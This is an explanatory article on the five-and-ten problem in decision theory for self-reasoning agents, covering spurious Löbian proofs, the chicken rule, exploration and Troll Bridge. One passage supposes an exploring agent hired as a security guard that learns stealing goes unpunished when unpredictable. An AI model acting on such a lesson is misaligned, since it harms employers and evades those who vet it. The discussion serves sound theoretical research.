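# The five-and-ten problem: is it a real obstacle for agents that reason about themselves?

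## How an agent can prove that the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It wants as much money as possible and nothing else depends on the choice, so it should take the $10. But an agent that knows its own program can reason about it without making a logical error, prove the sentence "if I take the $10, I get $0", and therefore take the $5. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong developed the puzzle in the early 2010s. It later became a central example for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI.

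Textbook decision theory avoids this problem by placing the agent outside the thing it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures. He can work out what any sequence of presses would produce without thinking about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Her choice is a fact about that world, so if she understands the world well enough, she can work out what she will choose before she chooses it. She will take only one action, and her knowledge then rules out the others, so it is unclear what it means for her to ask where they would have led.

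### Scoring an action that will not happen

Every decision theory has to score actions that the agent ends up not taking, and the main theories differ over how. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* defines evidential decision theory as judging an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes. Causal decision theory judges an option by what the agent believes it would cause. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it holds the million, while causal decision theory recommends taking both, because that causes a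 gain of $1,000 whatever the closed box holds.

Three newer theories also recommend one-boxing, but on different grounds. Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI summarized in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, tells an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), picks the policy that looks best before the agent takes any observation into account. Functional decision theory, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells an agent to do whatever would most likely turn out well if its decision algorithm output it, according to Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*.

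The simplest way to score an action is to condition on it, that is, to ask how probable a good outcome is given that the agent takes the action. Probability theory defines this as a ratio:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

Suppose Emmy knows she will take the $5. Then the probability that she takes the $10 is zero, and so is the probability that she takes the $10 and receives ten dollars, so the formula returns 0/0, which is undefined. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code already knows its own action, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because standard Bayesian probability gives every logical truth probability 1, and what a known program outputs is a logical truth.

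This failure is easy to notice because the calculation breaks down. But an agent that relies on proof still gets an answer, which can be wrong in a way that further reasoning won't correct.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

A proof-based agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I do this, I get that" and takes the action with the best proved result. The "if–then" in these sentences is the material conditional of formal logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. If the agent takes the $5, "I take the $10" is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get $0" are both true.

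The proofs are usually set in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can prove facts about both, including facts about what PA itself can prove. Logicians write □P for "P is provable", so □P → P means "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. PA therefore cannot prove □P → P for any sentence P that it cannot prove, even though □P → P asserts only that any PA proof of P is correct.

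The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is also provable, and so is "L is provable", because PA can check proofs. It follows that P is provable, and therefore true by the assumption that □P → P. This argument proves "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and P follows.

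*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* uses a small program to expose the flaw in the larger puzzle. The program takes the $5 if it can prove that it will take the $5, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be "the program takes the $5". A proof of P would lead the program to take the $5, which would make P true. PA can prove this from the program's code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. The program finds that proof and takes the $5 without using the value of either bill.

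### The two programs

Few people would write that rule on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant get the same behaviour from an agent whose rule looks sensible. They describe two programs, an agent A and a universe U, each of which can refer to the other's source code. In outline:

```
A():
    search, up to a fixed limit, for a proof of a sentence
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
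    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    if none does, return 10

U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10
```

The universe U pays out whatever the agent A picks. A takes the ten by default and switches to the five only if it finds a proof that the five pays more. Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". P can be derived as follows.

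1. Assume that P is provable.
2. The agent, given enough time, finds a proof of P or of some other sentence in which x is greater than y. Either way it returns 5.
3. Since A returns 5, U returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. Since A returns 5, "A returns 10" is false, and the second half of P is true as a material conditional with a false "if" part.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the two programs, and PA can carry them out, so PA proves □P → P.
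6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The if-then sentence about the ten is true only because the agent does not take the ten, and the agent does not take the ten because it has proved the sentence. For agents that do not work by proof, they use the broader term "spurious counterfactuals".

Every sentence PA proves here is true. PA can also prove "if A returns 10, then U returns 10". This does not contradict "if A returns 10, then U returns 0", because together the two sentences imply that A does not return 10, and it does not. A longer search does not help. An agent with a very short search finds no proof and takes the ten by default, while one that searches longer ends up with the five.

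Löb's theorem as stated above covers proofs of any length, but A stops searching at a limit. Strictly, the derivation must therefore use the statement "P has a proof within the limit" and a bounded version of the theorem, which holds when the limit is large enough. A large enough limit exists because the proof of P describes the agent's search without carrying it out, so the length of the proof grows much more slowly than the limit. Raising the limit from a million steps to a billion, for example, makes the proof only slightly longer.

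The derivation also depends on what the program does with its proofs. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Benja Fallenstein argues that an agent that compares actions is vulnerable because it relies on a sentence about an action that it then does not take. A "satisficer", by contrast, accepts any action that it can prove will bring in at least $7. It acts on a single sentence, "if I do this, I get at least $7", and by acting makes the "if" part true. If the proof system is sound, the agent then gets the money. Fallenstein's "meliorizer" example removes much of the hope that realistic agents are more like satisficers because they can seldom prove that an action is the best one available. A meliorizer has a fallback action and departs from it only on proof that something else is better. This modest, practical design is also that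 of program A above, and it fails when the ten is the fallback.

### Search order and uncertainty

Program A treats the two bills unequally, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because a proof can only lead it to take the five. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each action yields and then take the better action. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) works out exactly how this happens in a model where the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given sentence is provable in PA, so limits on proof length don't matter. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, asks the oracle whether "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable, and records the first payoff for which it is. Then it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.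 Benson-Tilsen proves that for each action the agent records either the true payoff or whichever payoff it tested first.

Suppose the first payoff the agent tests is 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. If PA proved that the agent will not take the ten, it would also prove every sentence beginning "if I take the ten". The agent would then record the 0 it tested first and take the five. So a proof that the agent will not take the ten would make it not take the ten, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. An agent that differs only in testing a payoff of 10 first for the ten takes the ten. The argument requires the agent to know the order in which it tests payoffs. Benson-Tilsen notes that without this knowledge, the step from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find this proof first" fails.

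Checking short proofs first works in the universe above, because it takes only a few lines to show that five yields 5 and ten yields 10, and the agent reaches those lines before any Löbian proof. But this remedy relies on the universe being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, described a universe that carries out a long computation before it pays out the larger sum. A proof that derives the larger sum by working through the universe's steps must follow that computation to its end. The spurious proof can skip it, because it doesn't depend on what happens on a branch that the agent does not take. Slepnev observed that the spurious proof therefore stays about the same length and can become much shorter than the other proof. If the long computation ends in a payout of 0 instead of 10, the agent may take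 the right action because of a spurious proof.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt the common suggestion that the problem disappears for real agents, which are never certain of their circumstances. One is that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual reasoning within that 95%. Suppose it concludes there that the ten is worth $0, and in the remaining 5% of cases it values the ten correctly at $10. Its overall estimate for the ten is then 50 cents, against $5 for the five.

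Their second reason concerns doubt about the agent's own workings. If a cosmic ray could strike the hardware and flip the decision, no action has probability zero. This removes the division by zero, but the resulting estimates may still be absurd. An agent nearly certain to turn left might reason that it would turn right only if its circuits were damaged, that a damaged agent would do all sorts of harm, and that it should therefore turn left. Its estimate for turning right is now well defined, but it is based on how a damaged agent would behave instead of on what lies to the right.

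### Where the problem came from

The question behind the puzzle is older than its Löbian form. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Gary Drescher discussed how a deterministic machine can make choices at all. He described an agent that moves towards some fruit and away from a cliff. It never goes over the cliff because it considered what would happen if it did. Choice therefore rests on what Drescher (2009) called the "would be-if" relation. The philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had each given a formal account of such a relation, but Drescher doubted that either was the right one for making choices, and he said at the end that he had not presented a theory of it.

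In a discussion on LessWrong the same year, Drescher showed how the relation can go wrong, using an agent whose actions are numbered and each worth its own number. After scoring action 7 at 7, the agent considers action 6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose 6. I am a utility maximizer, and I know that 7 is available, so 6 must be worth at least 7." The conclusion follows from these premises but is false. Yudkowsky replied that timeless decision theory blocks the inference with a device from Pearl's causal graphs. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the output of its own computation directly and cuts the links to whatever would normally determine that output, so it can't infer anything from the choice of 6 about its reasons for choosing it. Drescher agreed that this avoids the mistake. But in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) conceded that an algorithm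 to do this would be hard to exhibit, since the agent would first have to discover the right graph, with logical facts among its nodes.

The five and the ten first appeared in a retelling of Drescher's example. The name was in use by about the beginning of 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser's *So you want to save the world*, a list of open problems in AI safety, included the "5-and-10 problem" among the bugs in timeless decision theory and credited the description to Drescher. A commenter complained that Muehlhauser had explained it wrongly, and restated it: suppose I choose the $5; I am a money-optimizer, so $5 must be more than $10; therefore I should choose the $5. The correction suggests that readers had known the name for some time. In this early version, the agent overvalues the worse option because it trusts its own rationality, whereas the later Löbian agent undervalues the better option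 because it proves that it will not take it.

The Löbian version grew out of an attempt to make UDT precise. Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, online by August 2010, presented a world program that calls an agent program and returns a payoff. The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, that returning a given action implies a given payoff, and returns the action with the largest payoff it has found. In Newcomb's problem it easily proves that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box. Slepnev argued that implications with a false "if" part would do no harm. If the agent could derive a contradiction from the supposition that it takes some action, it could also derive an arbitrarily high payoff from it. It would then take that action, which would make PA inconsistent. This argument depends on the agent collecting all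 such proofs before it acts, so it does not protect Program A, which acts as soon as it has a proof in favour of the five.

A comment under the same post already described the danger for agents that use probabilities. In its example, the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent consults an outside source for the probability of logical statements. The source assigns 99% probability to the statement that action 1 implies a payoff of 1, and the same to the statement that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent therefore takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first vacuously because the agent didn't take action 1, so checking the source for accuracy would never reveal the fault.

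Slepnev credited Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. On 25 March 2012, after others had asked for a formal version, Slepnev posted one. Its agent receives a proof from a separate program, Q, instead of searching for one itself. The agent checks the proof and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1 the payoff is 5, and if it does not, the payoff is at most 5", and suppose Q searches all possible proofs for a proof of X and ignores everything else. If X is provable, Q finds the proof and the agent accepts it and takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Slepnev concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent take any action, so a source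 of proofs can be unsafe even if all its proofs are guaranteed to be valid.

Q is rigged, which limits what the example shows. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the early work on UDT, remarked in the comments that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in rejecting natural proofs. Another commenter asked whether an agent that went through proofs in order of length could fail the same way, and Slepnev did not know. The point about long computations in the same post made it plausible that an agent could fail this way by accident, and program A, published seven years later, has no rigged part. By then Nesov and Slepnev also had a fix, a rule that makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take.

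### Its place in the embedded agency agenda

Demski and Garrabrant use the puzzle to introduce a research programme. They divide the difficulties of being an embedded agent into four overlapping areas. *Decision theory*, which they take up first, concerns what it means to choose the best action when no function from actions to outcomes is given. *Embedded world-models* concerns how an agent can hold a useful picture of a world bigger than itself. *Robust delegation* concerns how an agent can build or become a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals. *Subsystem alignment* concerns how an agent can avoid producing parts of itself that work against the whole.

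The five-and-ten problem is the opening example in that area, ahead of Newcomb's problem and its relatives. The order reflects how the problems are connected. To choose between the bills, an agent has to pick out a part of the world that matches itself and treat the rest as depending on that part. In Newcomb's problem the world contains several such parts, because the predictor has a model of the agent, and it is unclear how many of them the agent should count as its own. Demski and Garrabrant list this among the open problems of decision theory, along with how to adapt UDT to agents that are uncertain about logic. The first problem on their list, which program A gets wrong, is how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took one action when it can prove that it will take another.

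## Repairs that hide the agent's choice from itself, and how Troll Bridge defeats them

Nesov and Slepnev's fix is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011, and Slepnev published a complete agent built on it later that year in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Slepnev's agent can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence, so it needs no limit on the length of proofs. It goes through three steps.

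1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev used two lemmas to show that this agent gets Newcomb's problem right, and the same reasoning works for the two bills. The first lemma is that PA proves the correct payoffs. "If I take the five, I get 5" and "if I take the ten, I get 10" both follow from the universe's code, without using the agent's code. The second is that PA proves no other payoffs. If it also proved "if I take the ten, I get 0", it would prove that the agent does not take the ten, because the agent can't get both 10 and 0. Step 1 would then make the agent take the ten, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if PA is sound,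 meaning that it proves only truths. The agent therefore compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten.

The rule blocks one step of the Löbian derivation. Without the rule, a proof that the ten is worthless leads the agent to take the five, which makes the proved sentence true. The rule would make the agent respond to the same proof by taking the ten, which would make the sentence false. PA can therefore no longer prove that the sentence is true if provable, which Löb's theorem requires.

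The agent's choice is as determined as before, and an outsider who trusts PA can still predict that the agent will take the ten. The agent's own logic, PA, can't prove this, because the second lemma relies on PA's soundness, which PA can't prove.

### Whether the rule is necessary

The agent in Benson-Tilsen's model has no explicit chicken rule, and its choice depends on which payoff it tests first for each action. Benson-Tilsen found that, ties aside, a worse action wins if its true payoff and its first-tested payoff are both higher than the payoff tested first for the better action. An agent that starts with "five gives 5" and "ten gives 0" takes the five because both figures for the five are above 0. If it starts with the highest possible payoff, 10, for both bills, it takes the ten because the five's true payoff is below 10.

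Testing the highest payoff first is another form of the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent will not take the ten, it would also prove "if I take the ten, I get 10". The agent would then record the best possible payoff for the action PA had proved it will not take.

Benson-Tilsen also proved that playing chicken is the only search order that guarantees the best action in every universe. With any other order, the search starts from a figure below the maximum for some action. If a second action actually yields more than that figure, the agent can end up taking the second action even where the first would have yielded more. The theorem covers only a narrow class of agents, which know their own search order and differ only in that order.

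Benson-Tilsen still found the strategy unappealing, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule or delete it. The rule carries over poorly to agents that use probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework from MIRI researchers, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

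### Bets that never pay out

An agent with sensible degrees of belief about mathematics might not need such a trick. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders who spot real patterns make money and gain more influence over the prices, while bad traders lose their money.

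Scott Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that such a market can still lead an agent to take the five every time. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets, which are void if their condition fails. It bets that the agent will get five if it takes the five, and less than five if it takes the ten. The agent consults the market and takes the five. The first bets were accurate and the second are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

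This is a worst case that need not arise in the plain choice between two bills. A comment under Garrabrant's post points out that a logical inductor handles this choice correctly if it gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proved and keeps its probabilities logically consistent. The example represents harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. In those problems the void bets are a real gap, since the agent has no experience of actions it never takes.

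Epsilon-exploration solves this problem by making the agent take every action with a small probability, at unpredictable moments. The trader's bets on the ten are then sometimes settled, and it loses money on them. Having the market merely assign the ten a small probability, as one commenter suggested, would not be enough, because the trader loses nothing on a void bet, however likely its condition looked beforehand. With exploration, Garrabrant's agent learns to take the ten in all but a small fraction of rounds.

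The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant note that it could otherwise treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule like the chicken rule, in which the agent takes a different action if it is too sure which action it will take.

An exploring agent that makes many decisions will sooner or later try something disastrous. A subtler problem is that exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who would never steal. A theft that comes from random exploration may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee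 it or regards it as a one-off. The agent may therefore learn from experience that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

Garrabrant gives a version with the two bills. The agent gets a reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so neither can foresee when the agent will explore. In the rounds where the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, so the ten always earns more. The agent settles on the ten and loses the larger reward. A causal decision theorist might defend this, since it amounts to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it is a failure for anyone who hoped that exploration would teach an agent to take one box.

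### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a deeper flaw, which is that PA proves the agent takes the action it avoids only if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent is going to take the five. PA can't rule out that it takes the ten, but only because PA can't rule out its own inconsistency. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including "the agent does not take the ten", and that proof would trigger the rule and make the agent take the ten.

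In the ordinary five-and-ten problem this is harmless, because the universe pays $10 for taking the ten whatever the agent's reason. Fallenstein changed the payoffs so that the reason matters. Taking the ten still pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, and then it pays $0. PA doesn't prove this, so the ten looks like the better choice. But the agent proves that taking the ten would pay $0, so it takes the five.

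Troll Bridge turns this flaw into a story. The results are Sam Eisenstat's, and Abram Demski wrote them up in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as inconsistent logic. The payoffs are:

```
U():
    if the agent crosses and PA proves a contradiction, return -10
    if the agent crosses and PA does not, return +10
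    if the agent does not cross, return 0
```

The agent looks for a proof in PA that crossing yields +10, then that staying yields +10, then that crossing yields 0, and then that staying yields 0. It takes the action named in the first of these statements that PA proves, and it stays if PA proves none of them. Because it checks high payoffs first, it resists the usual spurious proofs.

Here C means "the agent crosses", ¬C means "the agent does not cross" and ⊥ means a contradiction, so □⊥ means "PA proves a contradiction". PA can carry out the following argument.

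1. Assume □(C → U = −10): PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Assume also C: the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields +10 or 0. So □(C → U = +10) or □(C → U = 0).
4. Both of these payoffs conflict with −10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross: □¬C.
5. From ¬C, PA can derive every sentence that begins "if the agent crosses", including C → U = +10. A proof of that sentence makes the agent cross. PA can check this too, so □C.
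6. □C and □¬C together give □⊥.
7. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
8. Steps 2 to 7 show that C → U = −10 follows from the assumption in step 1. So PA proves □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C → U = −10.
10. PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the agent stays.

Demski's version first assumes C, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, but swapping the two assumptions fixes the proof.

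Staying is not in itself a mistake for this agent. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proof has no proof that crossing is safe. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when the agent should at most be unsure.

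One commenter objected that the result depends on an arbitrary detail, the "else" clause that tells the agent what to do if it proves nothing. If the default were to cross, the agent could cross without having proved anything about crossing, and step 3 would fail. Demski replied that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. The troll can also adapt, by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer appears to control the consistency of PA, but a circular argument still makes it certain of an explosion. The troll therefore has to suit the agent it faces, but a better default would not remove the problem.

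Other commenters thought that the agent was reasoning sensibly. They argued that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. So the bridge would blow up, and the agent should stay. Demski granted that this is not obviously wrong but compared it to a bad way of playing chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. The mistake is that the player has to work out where a move leads before deciding whether it is foolish.

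Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use that inference when it decides what to do. Demski agreed. On this account, which seems the best one, the agent goes wrong by treating its own action as evidence about itself.

Evidential decision theory faces the same charge in the Smoking Lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it would cause both the agent's crossing and the explosion. Demski suggested that evidential and proof-based agents behave alike because both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and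 seeing what follows. Demski was also generally dissatisfied with the Smoking Lesion setup and came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion".

### Agents that weigh the risk

Demski admitted that the proof-based agent might be defensible, and relied more on a probabilistic version. An agent that can weigh risks should cross if it thinks PA is probably consistent. In this version, the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. If crossing has probability 0, it crosses, and if staying has probability 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

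Assume again that PA proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so crossing cannot have had the higher expected payoff. The agent must have crossed because it assigned crossing probability zero, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves outright that it does. The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and does not cross.

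The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion has a payoff of -0.000001, while a safe crossing still has a payoff of 10. An agent that weighed the two would cross if it gave a safe crossing more than about a one in ten million chance. Demski's agent still refuses, because it gives the explosion probability 1. It is much harder to call the agent sane when it gives up a payoff of 10 to avoid such a tiny loss.

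Demski argued that the agent does not need to know every logical truth, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter objected that if "provable" means provable in PA, a limited agent may cross because it has not yet found the proof, and if it means "found by the agent's own search", Löb's theorem does not directly apply. Demski answered that a bounded version of the theorem should solve this problem under extra assumptions, but did not work out the details. The argument is therefore better supported for ideal reasoners than for limited ones.

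Exploration does not get the agent across either. An agent can force an action it would not otherwise choose in three ways: it can take the action because its probability is zero, because its probability is below some small threshold, or at random with a small probability. A troll that punishes crossing for a bad reason can punish all three. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 in a given round, and the agent crosses in that round anyway. Then it must either be exploring or have given crossing probability zero. The bridge blows up in both cases, so Löb's theorem applies again.

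Demski claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross for a long time, collect +10 repeatedly, and apparently learn that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the Löbian argument and stops crossing. Experience was supposed to correct bad reasoning about untaken actions, but here a proof overrides a long record of success. The argument does not affect learners that do no logical reasoning.

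### Shorter proofs and earlier stopping

Eisenstat originally devised Troll Bridge to refute a different repair. Researchers at a MIRI workshop had conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. Under their conjecture, if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would really happen if A were true.

In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat described an agent that takes action 1 if it can prove that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2, which yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. As in Troll Bridge, PA proves that action 1 yields 0. If the agent's search has a length limit, the length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of the limit. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than the limit, because the agent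 would otherwise find it and take action 1. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong answer, and raising the limit widens the gap between the two proofs' lengths.

Eisenstat traced the error to an inference from the agent's action back to the successful proof search that must have caused it. The inference is valid, but it is not what people mean when they ask what an action would lead to. Workshop participants later revived the conjecture with a new measure of distance between statements, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too, according to an update to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

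One commenter proposed having the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, and also suggested a way for it to undo a line of thought it regrets. Demski doubted that either could work in general. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still poor. An agent that undoes a line of thought must either remember something of why it did so, which may reveal the dangerous fact, or forget the line of thought completely and lose whatever it learned.

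An agent without the chicken rule or something like it is open to spurious proofs in problems as simple as the choice between two bills, but an agent with the rule can fail at the bridge. Demski thought that ordinary spurious proofs were much more common and that dropping the rule would therefore be a bad trade, and allowed that Troll Bridge might be too hard to require agents to solve. A more radical alternative is an agent that can expect +10 from crossing even though its logic proves −10. An agent whose expectations about its actions follow everything its logic entails will accept the Löbian proof and not cross.

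## Whether "what if I had acted otherwise?" has a right answer

Suppose an agent expects to gain from crossing the bridge, but its logic proves the opposite. That expectation can be sensible only if "what I would get if I crossed" means something different from "what follows logically from the sentence 'I cross'". Soares and Fallenstein explain why they think a theory of choice needs the first meaning in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

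Their argument starts from the idea that choosing means comparing what would happen under each available action. If the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code and returns 5, "this program returns 10" is logically false. So to evaluate taking the ten, the agent must ask what would happen if a logical falsehood were true. Researchers in this field call a claim about what would happen in such a case a logical counterfactual, and philosophers call it a counterpossible.

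Some counterpossibles seem sensible. For example, if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), internet encryption would fail. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this claim would still seem right after someone had proved that P and NP differ. But anything follows from a contradiction, so formal logic would then give no reason to prefer the claim to its opposite.

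They examine two ways of computing such claims. One resembles Yudkowsky's use of Pearl's graphs. The agent sets the node for its own algorithm's output and works out what else changes. Suppose two copies of a program play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both moves depend on the same node, so cooperating yields 2, defecting yields 1, and the program cooperates. Drawing the graph is the hard part, as Yudkowsky had conceded. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in another machine, even if it were disguised or written in a different programming language. It would also need a rule for how changing one logical fact affects others, such as the output of a program that relies on a rough model of the agent.

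The other way is a proof search like Benson-Tilsen's, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst and picks the first action that PA proves leads to the outcome being tested. Nobody has to locate the agent's copies, because a proof about the code covers all of them. But the method fails when PA can't prove what an action leads to, and it can give wrong answers about other programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low" in a world where the outcome is worth 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search tries Med before High, it picks Med as the program's best option.

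This error disappears when the program being studied runs the same search, because testing the best outcome first then works like the chicken rule. The method can therefore guide an agent's own choices without correctly describing what would happen if a given program acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether questions about such impossible behaviour are meaningful.

### Cutting the action out of the world model

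The trouble may lie only in the material conditional. Causal decision theory uses a different conditional and gives the right answer for the two bills. In Pearl's version, the agent disconnects its physical action from the causes of that action, sets the action to "take the ten", and traces the effects to a payoff of $10. A proof that the agent will take the five doesn't change this result, because the proof concerns only the disconnected causes.

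*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a similar case. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An evidential agent that expects to take the $1 reasons that it would take the $100 only if a ray had struck, which would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1. A causal agent ignores this correlation and takes the $100.

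The objection to causal surgery is that it ignores the logical link between an agent's move and its copy's. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma above against an exact copy, and let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Surgery on the agent's own move leaves p unchanged, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The agent therefore defects whatever p is, and so does the copy, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Dai and Yudkowsky developed their theories partly to avoid this result. FDT intervenes on the output of the decision function instead of on the physical action. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that several implementations of one function then have identical results even under a counterfactual supposition, for logical and not causal reasons.

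The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, accepts the result. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he holds that defecting against one's twin is rational, even though two irrational players would do better. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would use causal decision theory and make the agent care about others.

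The five-and-ten problem can't settle this dispute, because it contains no copies or predictors. If Schwarz is right, the argument for logical counterfactuals fails because needing counterfactuals to make a choice doesn't mean needing impossible ones. Causal surgery still requires someone to specify where to cut. Soares and Fallenstein note that an accurate model of a machine contains transistors and no single node marked "the agent's action", and that the boundary is harder to draw if the agent runs on several machines. In the choice between two bills, though, the place to cut is obvious because the universe program refers to the agent by name.

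### Supposing a different agent

It may be possible to keep the link to copies and predictors without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz asks why an FDT agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Such agents are possible, so this is an ordinary supposition. The impossibility arises because Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is certain that it follows FDT, and they hold its following FDT fixed under every supposition. Schwarz found no argument in their paper for doing so.

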